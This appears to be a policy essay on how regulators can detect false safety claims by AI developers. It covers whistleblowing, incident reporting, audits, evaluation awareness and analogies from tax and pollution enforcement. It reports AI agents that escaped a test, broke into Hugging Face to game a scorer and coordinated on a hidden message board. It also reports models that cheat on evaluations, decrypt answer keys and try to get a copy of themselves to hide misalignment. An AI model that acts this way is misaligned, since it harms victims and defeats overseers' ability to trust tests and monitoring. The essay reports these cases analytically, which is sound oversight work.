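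Legal protection for these informants is recent. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning to early users that the law did not yet protect them from retaliation for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered such reports since 2 August 2026. But the directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so an engineer employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it. California's statute protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", and it is unclear whether an agency in Brussels counts. Anonymity would probably protect her better than either law.

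Neither SB 53 nor the directive provides rewards for informants. Informants can be rewarded only if a lie also breaks certain older laws, such as the False Claims Act or securities laws. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. An engineer could therefore earn a large sum by showing that a false system card misled investors, but nothing for showing that it misled Californians about a bioweapons test. Adding a reward to SB 53 would not change much by itself, because even a 30 percent share of the maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, and a senior researcher's shares may be worth far more.

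### Incident reports

Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours in an emergency. The report must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from January 2027.

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed gives signatories two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten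 for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

Reporting duties help to expose lies because each report is a dated record that later evidence may contradict. A company that files nothing has broken the law even if it never said anything false, and its employees have a simple violation to report.

Reporting duties fail when the law defines an incident too narrowly, as SB 53 did in the case of the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena, in Lawfare, cite the attack as a reason for stronger information-sharing requirements. There is also no general federal duty to report incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained that he could not be sure the attack was unprecedented because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

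SB 53's deadlines for reporting incidents start only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly has less to report. The law partly makes up for this by letting members of the public report incidents through the same system. But the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, while it only "may" review reports from the public.

### Victims and outside investigators

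When an AI agent breaks into another company, the victim has its own records, which the developer cannot edit. The best-documented example is the Hugging Face attack, which shows how quickly outsiders can establish a fact that a developer has not disclosed. OpenAI was not lying about the attack, because it did not know its agents were responsible.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report; Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026); Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026); and Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

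| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Models under test reach the open internet, and an internal OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. On-call staff trace the activity to agents using an improvised message board and decide that the test can continue |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks. OpenAI does not know about it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent seems to have broken in. It does not know whose |
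| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

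Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI connected it to the agents. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Hugging Face therefore had evidence pointing to OpenAI whether or not OpenAI cooperated, and OpenAI would have had difficulty explaining the server name if it had denied everything.

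Some OpenAI staff saw agents misbehave in May and June, but no published account mentions any of them warning an outsider. The staff on call thought the June alert did not justify stopping a test, so they may have thought there was nothing to report. Whistleblower law does little for people who don't think anything is seriously wrong.

Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. Its security engineers could reconstruct more than 17,000 automated actions, a figure KQED reported from the company's 16 July notice. A small hospital might have noticed only a slow server. Outsiders had found only some of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI later admitted to California's investigators.

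One victim's disclosure can lead to more disclosures. On 28 July the cloud company Modal revealed that OpenAI's agents had also used one of its customers' systems (Doan and Anderson, *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*). Late the same day OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials on a small number of services. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI.

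A victim's records can also support a developer. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's technical account, published on 29 July, backed up OpenAI's claim that the models had not acted with malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The outside investigators came from METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

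The investigators also corrected the public account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In July OpenAI had said the agents were looking for secret information to cheat with on a cybersecurity test. Forlini reports that, according to the investigators, the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could get it to accept their answers as legitimate solutions. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still described an attempt to steal solutions. Only people who had read the agents' recorded reasoning could have challenged that account.

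OpenAI decided what the investigators could see. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, says they could study only one week of a two-month episode and could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days and later asked them back twice. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until its last day. The team had so much material that it used AI models to read it, and those models tended to accept the rogue agents' explanations. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important, and the investigators could not examine it.

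OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for these limits, such as running its business and protecting its secrets, but a dishonest company could use the same limits to keep investigators away from whatever it had lied about. METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder.

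### Business customers

Companies that build products on a model can compare its provider's claims with what the model does. For example, a model's documentation might claim that it refuses to write malicious software, but a customer's engineers might find, without access to the provider's records, that it agrees if they rephrase the request.

In the EU, a company that has built an AI system on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which cover documentation, risk assessment and incident reporting. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the complaint to give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the claim.

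A complaint to the Commission can't be anonymous. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but a provider may guess from the details who sent one, and a customer whose product depends on the provider's model has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. So the most useful complaints may come from customers who have already switched to a rival.

Anyone can also complain to the AI Office under Article 85. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, complainants must also give their names, and the complaint must concern an AI system that the AI Office supervises. A researcher who believes a developer misdescribed its model's tests, but who neither works with the developer nor builds on the model, can't use any of these formal channels. She can still write to the office, but she has no special status.

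Customers see only the finished product, not a developer's confidential replies to the Commission, so they cannot tell whether those replies are true.

### Court discovery

Discovery in an American lawsuit gives outsiders more access to a company's internal information than almost anything else. Lawyers can obtain emails and logs and question executives under oath. An executive who lies in that testimony risks a perjury conviction, while a false statement in a system card mostly exposes the company to a fine.

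Discovery in a lawsuit is also slow. Private notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2017 came out through discovery in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and a court unsealed them only in January 2026. Before discovery, a plaintiff must usually file a complaint strong enough to survive a request to dismiss it, based on what is already public. Courts often let companies keep the evidence confidential between the parties, and a settlement can keep it from becoming public. Discovery therefore seldom uncovers a lie that nobody suspected, but it can prove one that an accident or an informant has already exposed.

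Subpoenas and lawsuits can expose a false statement only if the evidence still exists. Before anyone expects a lawsuit, a company can often delete old test logs as a matter of routine. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only what developers redact from published documents, not the raw logs behind them. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in August and that other states asked the company to preserve its records.

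### Private auditors

An auditor can look at what customers and victims never see, including test records and the settings of internal safeguards. Many new laws and promises about audits appeared in 2026, but they vary greatly in how binding they are.

| Arrangement | Can anyone enforce it? | Who pays the auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: yearly independent audits from 2028 | Yes, with the law's ordinary penalties | The developer |
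| California AB 1405 and SB 813: registration and a voluntary credential for auditors | Registration, yes; no developer has to hire an auditor | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Embedded evaluators promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Not directly | No public rule |
| White House accord: external auditors for the companies that signed | No | Presumably the company |

Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's two laws leave audits optional, and developers with the most to hide are the least likely to agree to one.

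The promises of September 2026 are weaker still. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. President Trump called it "morally binding" and promised to name someone to oversee it, but it is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company for ignoring it.

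A company could make such a promise enforceable by writing it into its frontier AI framework, because SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. The protection would last only until the company changed the framework. A developer that publicly claimed to have embedded evaluators when it had none could also face a deception claim under the older laws.

Auditors fail most obviously when they depend on the company they audit. Under the Illinois law the developer must obtain the audit, so it will normally choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Researchers ran a trial with pollution auditors in India to test what happens when companies lose that control. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, according to a METR statement quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face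 incident*. But auditors can also depend on companies for access. A footnote in METR's report mentions its need for "strong working relationships with companies", which can decide whom to invite back.

Auditors also face little legal risk for a false report. SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to frontier developers and does not mention auditors. The penalties in the Illinois law also seem aimed at developers, so an auditor who approved a false claim would probably be liable only under general law, which is fairly lenient. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), which concerned a computer company's accounts, the California Supreme Court held that a careless auditor is generally liable for negligence only to its client. Outsiders can sue an auditor for fraud, or for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor meant the report to influence them. A town harmed by a model that a careless auditor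 had approved would have to argue that the report was written for its benefit.

California's Attorney General might have an easier case under the Unfair Competition Law, because an auditor's false public report can deceive people like any other false business claim.

A developer takes a greater risk when it deceives its own auditor, because SB 53 bans lies about catastrophic risk even if the public never sees them. An honest auditor who asks precise questions can therefore turn a vague claim into one that the Attorney General can punish. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators who report such a lie. A confidentiality agreement may also make them hesitate to report it.

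### How likely detection is for three kinds of lie

Several of these sources could expose the same lie, but some lies are unlikely to be exposed by any of them. The example company from the previous section stands to gain $50 million from a lie. At the maximum fine under Article 101, lying stops paying once the probability of detection exceeds 8.3 percent, and at the rate of the Facebook fine, the threshold is 57 percent. The figures below for this company are guesses, chosen to show how the chances of detection combine.

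A public incident can expose a false statement. Suppose a company denies that its agent broke into another business. If the victim noticed the attack, its logs may identify the company, as Hugging Face's could have done. If there is an 80 percent chance that this evidence exposes the lie, a 70 percent chance that the regulator brings a case, and an 80 percent chance that it wins, the company has about a 45 percent chance of being penalized. That easily deters the lie at the maximum fine but not at the lower one. If only one victim in four notices an attack, the chance falls to 11 percent. The company can't be sure in advance which victims will notice, which gives it a reason to be honest.

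**An internal test result.** Suppose the company reports that its model failed 50 bioweapons tests that nobody ran. There is no victim with a second set of records. Outsiders may show that the released model can do something dangerous, but the company can answer that its own testers missed it. Exposure then depends mainly on the people who know. If each of them has a 2 percent chance of reporting the lie within the five years the Commission has to impose a fine, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of n people speaks is

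exposure: 1 − 0.98^n

The chance that at least one person speaks out is about 10 percent if five people know of the lie and about 33 percent if 20 do. If the regulator sues in half of these cases and wins 60 percent of its suits, the detection probability is 3 percent with five people and 10 percent with 20. At least 17 people would have to know before the maximum fine deterred the lie. People's decisions to speak are not independent. Colleagues may reassure one another that somebody senior has dealt with the problem, or one resignation may encourage others. Even so, a falsehood agreed by a small team is much safer for the company than one that passes through several departments, because fewer people can reveal it.

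**Whether a safeguard was on.** Suppose the company claims that an automated monitor ran during every internal test last spring, when it was off for half of them. Users can probe a filter in the public product, but neither they nor a government tester can check whether an internal monitor was running months ago. Perhaps three engineers know the settings, so on the same assumptions the probability of detection is under 2 percent. It rises sharply if an agent causes an accident, because investigators and plaintiffs then ask what the monitor recorded. OpenAI published its account of missed warnings only after Hugging Face had found the attack. Without an accident, the best chance is an auditor who compares the monitor's logs with the list of tests before the company deletes the logs.

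## Honest errors and silence

The detection estimates so far assume that a company knows its statement is false. But companies can also mislead a regulator by mistake, and they can avoid misleading anyone by saying very little. The argument for relying on penalties assumes that developers know the truth about their models, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives good reasons to doubt that they do.

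### Three states of knowledge

Suppose the AI Office asks a developer whether its model can break into a hospital's network without human help, and the model can. A developer that does not answer "yes" is in one of three positions.

| Position | Answer | Effect of a penalty for lying |
|---|---|---|
| Lie: the developer's tests revealed the ability | "No" | Deters the lie, if the penalty and the chance of detection are high enough |
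| Admitted ignorance: the developer has not tested, or its results are unclear | "We don't know" | None |
| Honest error: the developer's tests missed the ability | "No" | None |

A regulator may be unable to tell a lie from an honest error, because each is a "no" with a reassuring test report attached. Suppose 10 models out of 100 have the ability and developers' tests detect it in six. If every developer is honest, they will answer "no" for 94 models, and four of those answers will be wrong. A fine large enough to end all lying would not change those four answers.

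A developer that admits ignorance shows the regulator where to test. Under Article 101, "we have not tested this" should count as a complete answer. But for a model with systemic risk, that answer may also reveal a breach of the duty to evaluate under Article 55, so the company has some reason to sound more certain than it is.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers judge models largely by how they behave in tests, which is sound only if the models behave the same way elsewhere. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

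In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment on this problem. They had trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In tests, one of the models, o3, went from taking covert actions 13 percent of the time to 0.4 percent. According to Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the researchers also found that the model's reasoning about being tested made covert actions rarer, so the training may have improved the model less than the scores suggest. If OpenAI had published only the 0.4 percent figure, its report would have been accurate but would have given too favourable a picture of the model in use.

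*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of the British AI Security Institute, measured how well models recognise tests. The researchers gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The results show that models can recognise a test when asked, but not that they think about it unprompted or act on it.

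Developers cannot tell whether a model has noticed it is being tested by reading what it writes. Heidari and colleagues studied six models with public weights and found that a simple classifier working on each model's internal state could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model had noticed the test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models also very rarely mention being tested, though they are probably sometimes aware of it.

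The effect of awareness of being tested on a model's behaviour is less clear. Heidari and colleagues cite one group that found little effect on benchmark results and another that found awareness made Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refuse more requests in a safety test. Awareness can also make a model look more capable than it is. While working through 1,266 difficult web-search questions, Claude Opus 4.6 twice concluded that it was in a test, identified the test and decrypted the answer key.

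In one case, an outside evaluator's refusal to assess a frontier model's alignment was more useful to regulators than a pass would have been. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### One model, three estimates

A test can also give a result that nobody knows how to score. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

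| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and a developer could have defended any of them in good faith, as long as it explained the scoring.

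METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach Critical, the top level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below High, the next level down. METR's conclusion is compatible with that claim but does not confirm it, since a model could be High without being Critical. Both judgements may well be right, but METR, an expert evaluator with access to the model, could not settle the question by measurement and relied partly on the company's own figures.

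### What monitoring missed

If tests are unreliable, a developer can monitor its models during everyday internal use. METR was encouraged that OpenAI's monitoring had caught misconduct by GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to make another copy of the model hide evidence of misalignment. But METR added that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

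Anthropic has expressed more confidence about one of its own models. In a February review, METR (2026) lists the claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that its assessment "found no evidence" of dangerous misaligned goals and that the model was "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from us". If the model had hidden such goals, the statement about evidence would still be true, but the statement about the model's ability would be wrong without Anthropic knowing it.

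The Hugging Face attack shows how a company can be wrong about events recorded in its own logs. OpenAI's staff looked into an alert about the agents on 27 June but did not connect the agents with the break-in until 20 July. If the Commission had asked on 15 July whether any OpenAI agent had attacked another company, OpenAI would presumably have said no and believed it. One case cannot show how often monitoring fails, and neither can the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California's investigators, because they include only those the company noticed.

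Reporting duties have the same limit. SB 53 can require a report when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but if the deception succeeds, the developer does not know it has anything to report.

### Whether a duty of care makes companies look

A penalty that covers only deliberate lies gives a company no reason to look for its own mistakes. Article 101's negligence standard and SB 53's reasonableness test can also make a company liable for a claim it never checked.

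Suppose the company from the earlier examples, which faces a maximum fine of $600 million under Article 101, wants to tell the Commission that its model lacks a dangerous capability. A $2 million test would show whether this is true, and has a 10 percent chance of finding the capability. If the company makes the statement without testing and is wrong, it has a 10 percent chance of paying the maximum fine. The expected fine without testing is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × $600 million, or $6 million, so testing is cheaper. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, the expected fine is $10,000, far less than the cost of the test.

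That calculation leaves out the cost of a delayed release. If the test reveals the capability and the company reports it honestly, the release may slip by a month, which would cost $50 million. Testing then costs an average of $7 million ($2 million plus 10 percent of $50 million), so the company does slightly better by not testing.

| | Detection probability above which testing is cheaper |
|---|---|
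| Maximum fine ($600 million), ignoring the cost of bad news | 3.3 percent |
| Maximum fine, including the cost of bad news | 11.7 percent |
| Fine at the rate the Commission imposed on Facebook ($88 million), including the cost of bad news | 80 percent |

Lawyers can also obtain bad test results through discovery, and an email that records one can turn a careless false statement into a knowing one under laws that require scienter. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed that companies may investigate product risks less when they must disclose whatever they find, because a company that is free to stay silent can run a test without revealing what it finds.

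American courts can treat a company's deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the company believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. But a developer that never commissioned a test may have had no particular belief about what it would show.

It is also hard to say what a reasonable developer would do when no reliable test exists. Companies will point to common practice, but that may not be an adequate defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did not carry them either. A regulator could similarly argue that a test the model easily recognises is not good enough, even if every developer uses it.

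A company's own rules can also reward it for not knowing what its models can do. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that OpenAI read its framework as requiring extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex only if the model had long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to evaluate. Under such a rule, a company without a good test avoids the safeguards. OpenAI was more cautious about the model's cyber capability, which it treated as High without proof. If a framework assumed every dangerous capability was present until tests ruled it out, the company would have a reason to develop the tests it lacks.

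The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but lets providers decide how thoroughly to do so. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, so a company that promises fewer assessments has less to report. The duty of care therefore probably encourages some investigation in the EU and adds little in California.

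### The argument that liability produces silence

Critics of SB 53 argue that its ban on misleading statements gives developers a new reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, especially in interviews and blog posts that no law requires. Defenders reply that developers cannot stay silent, because they have to publish and file reports on their risk assessments.

The defenders are right about the required documents, though SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. Their reply doesn't cover a researcher's talk or a chief executive's essay, which may warn the public more plainly than a system card. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and bland reports would defeat much of that purpose even if they were accurate.

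Still, the critics probably exaggerate the effect of this ban. A researcher who says "our tests suggest this could help a novice, but we aren't sure" runs little risk under a law that exempts honest and reasonable statements. The maximum penalty is also only $1 million, and if that is too little to deter profitable lies, it is unlikely to keep companies from publishing useful warnings. Company lawyers may advise silence anyway, since defending a lawsuit can cost more than the fine.

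Article 101 is a much bigger threat, but it applies mainly to answers the Commission has demanded, and a company that doesn't answer can also be fined.

### What companies published in 2026

If liability made companies more guarded, their safety frameworks should have become vaguer after SB 53 took effect. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments across 12 revisions. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

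Readers who relied on the companies' own changelogs and announcements would have missed many of these changes. Where these accounts existed, they did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes and omitted 30 percent entirely. Companies failed to clearly disclose 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly by AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It removed the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

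Little of this can be blamed on SB 53, because commitments were already weakening before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Weakenings made up 78 percent of changes in revisions completed before that date and 72 percent in later ones. Zhu's sample is too small to show that the law had any effect, and language models did much of the classification, with no second human coder to check it.

Competition is a more likely cause. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, in some cases because competitors might not pause. It also found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. The laws seem to have led companies to publish more, but not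 to be more precise.

There is less evidence about redactions, because nobody seems to have counted them. System cards do not seem to be getting much shorter. A 2026 Anthropic report that Heidari and colleagues cite on evaluation awareness has at least 149 pages. OpenAI was still sharing internal incidents with METR in June, six months after SB 53 took effect. The lawsuit that California filed in November, which relies partly on OpenAI's own reports, may test the industry's openness more than SB 53 has.

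### Boilerplate in securities filings

American companies have for decades faced liability for misleading investors, and accounting researchers have studied how they respond. Some of the evidence supports the critics. In 1995 Congress protected many company forecasts from lawsuits if they came with meaningful warnings. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that technology companies published more forecasts afterwards, which suggests that the fear of lawsuits had kept some of them quiet. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies disclosed less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. OpenAI could react in the same way.

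Liability can also make companies disclose bad news sooner. Douglas Skinner argued in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994) that companies often announce poor earnings early, partly because a long silence would make a lawsuit more expensive.

Mandatory disclosure has not prevented vague reporting. Since 2005, the SEC has required most listed companies to describe their main risks in annual reports. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that annual reports grew longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, and that risk warnings were a main reason for the added length. Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu (2021) found that courts and SEC reviewers were less likely to object to risk warnings that were long and full of boilerplate. But John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them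 and that investors took notice, so the warnings have some value.

An AI developer can similarly choose between vague and specific statements. "Our models may be able to assist cyberattacks" is nearly impossible to prove false. "The model succeeded in three of 50 attempts, with its tools switched on" gives a regulator far more information, but an investigator can check it against the logs. A law that punishes false statements without requiring specific ones therefore encourages developers to be vague.

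Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for details such as how many attempts the testers made, how they scored cheating, and how often the model mentioned being tested. SB 53 gives California no such power. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment in their frameworks and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. A marked-up copy of the old text would largely achieve this.

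## What other regulated industries show

Tax offices, pollution boards, and the agencies that approve cars, aircraft and nuclear plants have also relied for decades on reports from the people they regulate. Researchers, prosecutors and crash investigators have worked out how often some of those reports were false and what made them more accurate.

### Income that someone else also reports

Income tax allows the clearest comparison because a taxpayer faces the same penalties for hiding wages, which the employer also reports to the tax office, as for hiding income that nobody else reports.

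Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax inspectors thoroughly audited a random half and found that people had hidden well under 1 percent of the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported, but roughly 40 percent of the income that no third party reported. Because third parties report most Danish income, overall evasion was only about 2 percent.

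The following year the tax agency sent letters to some people in both groups, threatening either a certain audit or a 50 percent chance of one. The letters led people to declare more of the income that only they knew about, and the threat of a certain audit worked better. The letters made no difference to income that third parties reported, since people were already declaring nearly all of it. They changed behaviour by raising the chance of an audit, while the fine stayed the same.

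People who want to cheat on their taxes might choose work whose income nobody else reports, which would make the contrast misleading. But in the study, having self-reported income predicted evasion much better than sex, age or marital status did, so opportunity seems to matter more than character.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, finds the same pattern in its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), the source of the rates below.

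| Who else reports the income | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| A third party, which also withholds the tax | Wages | 1 percent |
| A third party, without withholding | Interest, dividends | 6 percent |
| Nobody, or almost nobody | Sole traders' profits, rent, royalties | 55 percent |

Fines alone cannot explain the 1 percent figure. The US penalty for tax fraud is 75 percent of the unpaid tax, so a worker who hides $1,000 of tax risks paying $1,750. By the deterrence formula, the worker gains on average by hiding it unless the chance of being caught is above 57 percent, and the IRS audits fewer than one individual return in 100. Workers report their wages accurately because the IRS's computers compare each return with the employer's statement, which makes detection almost certain and costs very little.

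Fear of detection cannot fully explain tax compliance either, because people still report nearly half of the income that no one else reports to the tax authority. Some are probably honest by conviction, and others may overestimate the risk of an audit. An AI developer's managers may be honest too, but their lawyers will estimate the risk of being caught more accurately.

The American figures have limits. The misreporting rates date from 2014 to 2016, and the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the 2022 projections assume behaviour has not changed since. The IRS also raises its estimates to account for income that its auditors miss, so the 55 percent depends partly on a statistical model. The IRS has delayed the update it was due to publish in autumn 2025, according to Barry Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Johnson,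 who was the agency's chief data officer when it produced the 2022 figures, warns that the delay will make it harder to see how recent staffing changes affect compliance.

US taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, or 15 percent of what they owed. Individuals underreported $381 billion in income tax, of which $179 billion came from income with little or no outside reporting. Nonfarm sole traders accounted for $117 billion of that, according to *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, an analysis by the budget think tank CRFB.

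Only the developer holds the records behind most of its safety claims, just as only a sole trader holds the records of their profits. Training compute is an exception when the developer rents its chips, because the cloud company has records too. If cloud companies filed their bills directly with the regulator, as employers file wage statements, a developer would have little to gain from a false figure. But Article 91 of the AI Act does not cover cloud companies, and they may report less reliably than employers. An employer has a reason to report wages, because it deducts them from its taxable profit, whereas several large cloud companies have invested billions in the developers that rent their chips.

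### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An independent auditor could supply outside data where there is no employer or bank to do so. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different way of organising these audits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

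The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's largest cities, and randomly assigned about half of them to the new system.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Independent checks on the auditor | None as a routine | A second team repeats 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
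| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29 percent | About 6 percent |

Under the existing system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Some auditors had probably never taken a measurement, because the usual fee was lower than the cost of collecting and analysing the samples. If safety audits of AI models become surprisingly cheap, regulators should suspect that some auditors are not doing the tests.

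The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the change. Auditors also reported much more pollution when accuracy began to affect their pay. The researchers introduced the other changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

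The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made almost all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The estimated cut falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Gujarat already had severe penalties before the experiment. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, close factories, or cut off their water and electricity. It used its powers against factories quite often when it had evidence of a violation, and kept the harshest measures for the worst polluters. But it barely reviewed the audit reports because it assumed they were unreliable. The dirtiest factories had reason to fear these penalties only once the reports became independent and credible.

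*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment by the same researchers on the region's factories. They doubled official inspections at some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits chosen by the regulator's own staff. A regulator with some idea of where the problems are may therefore do better than one that inspects purely at random.

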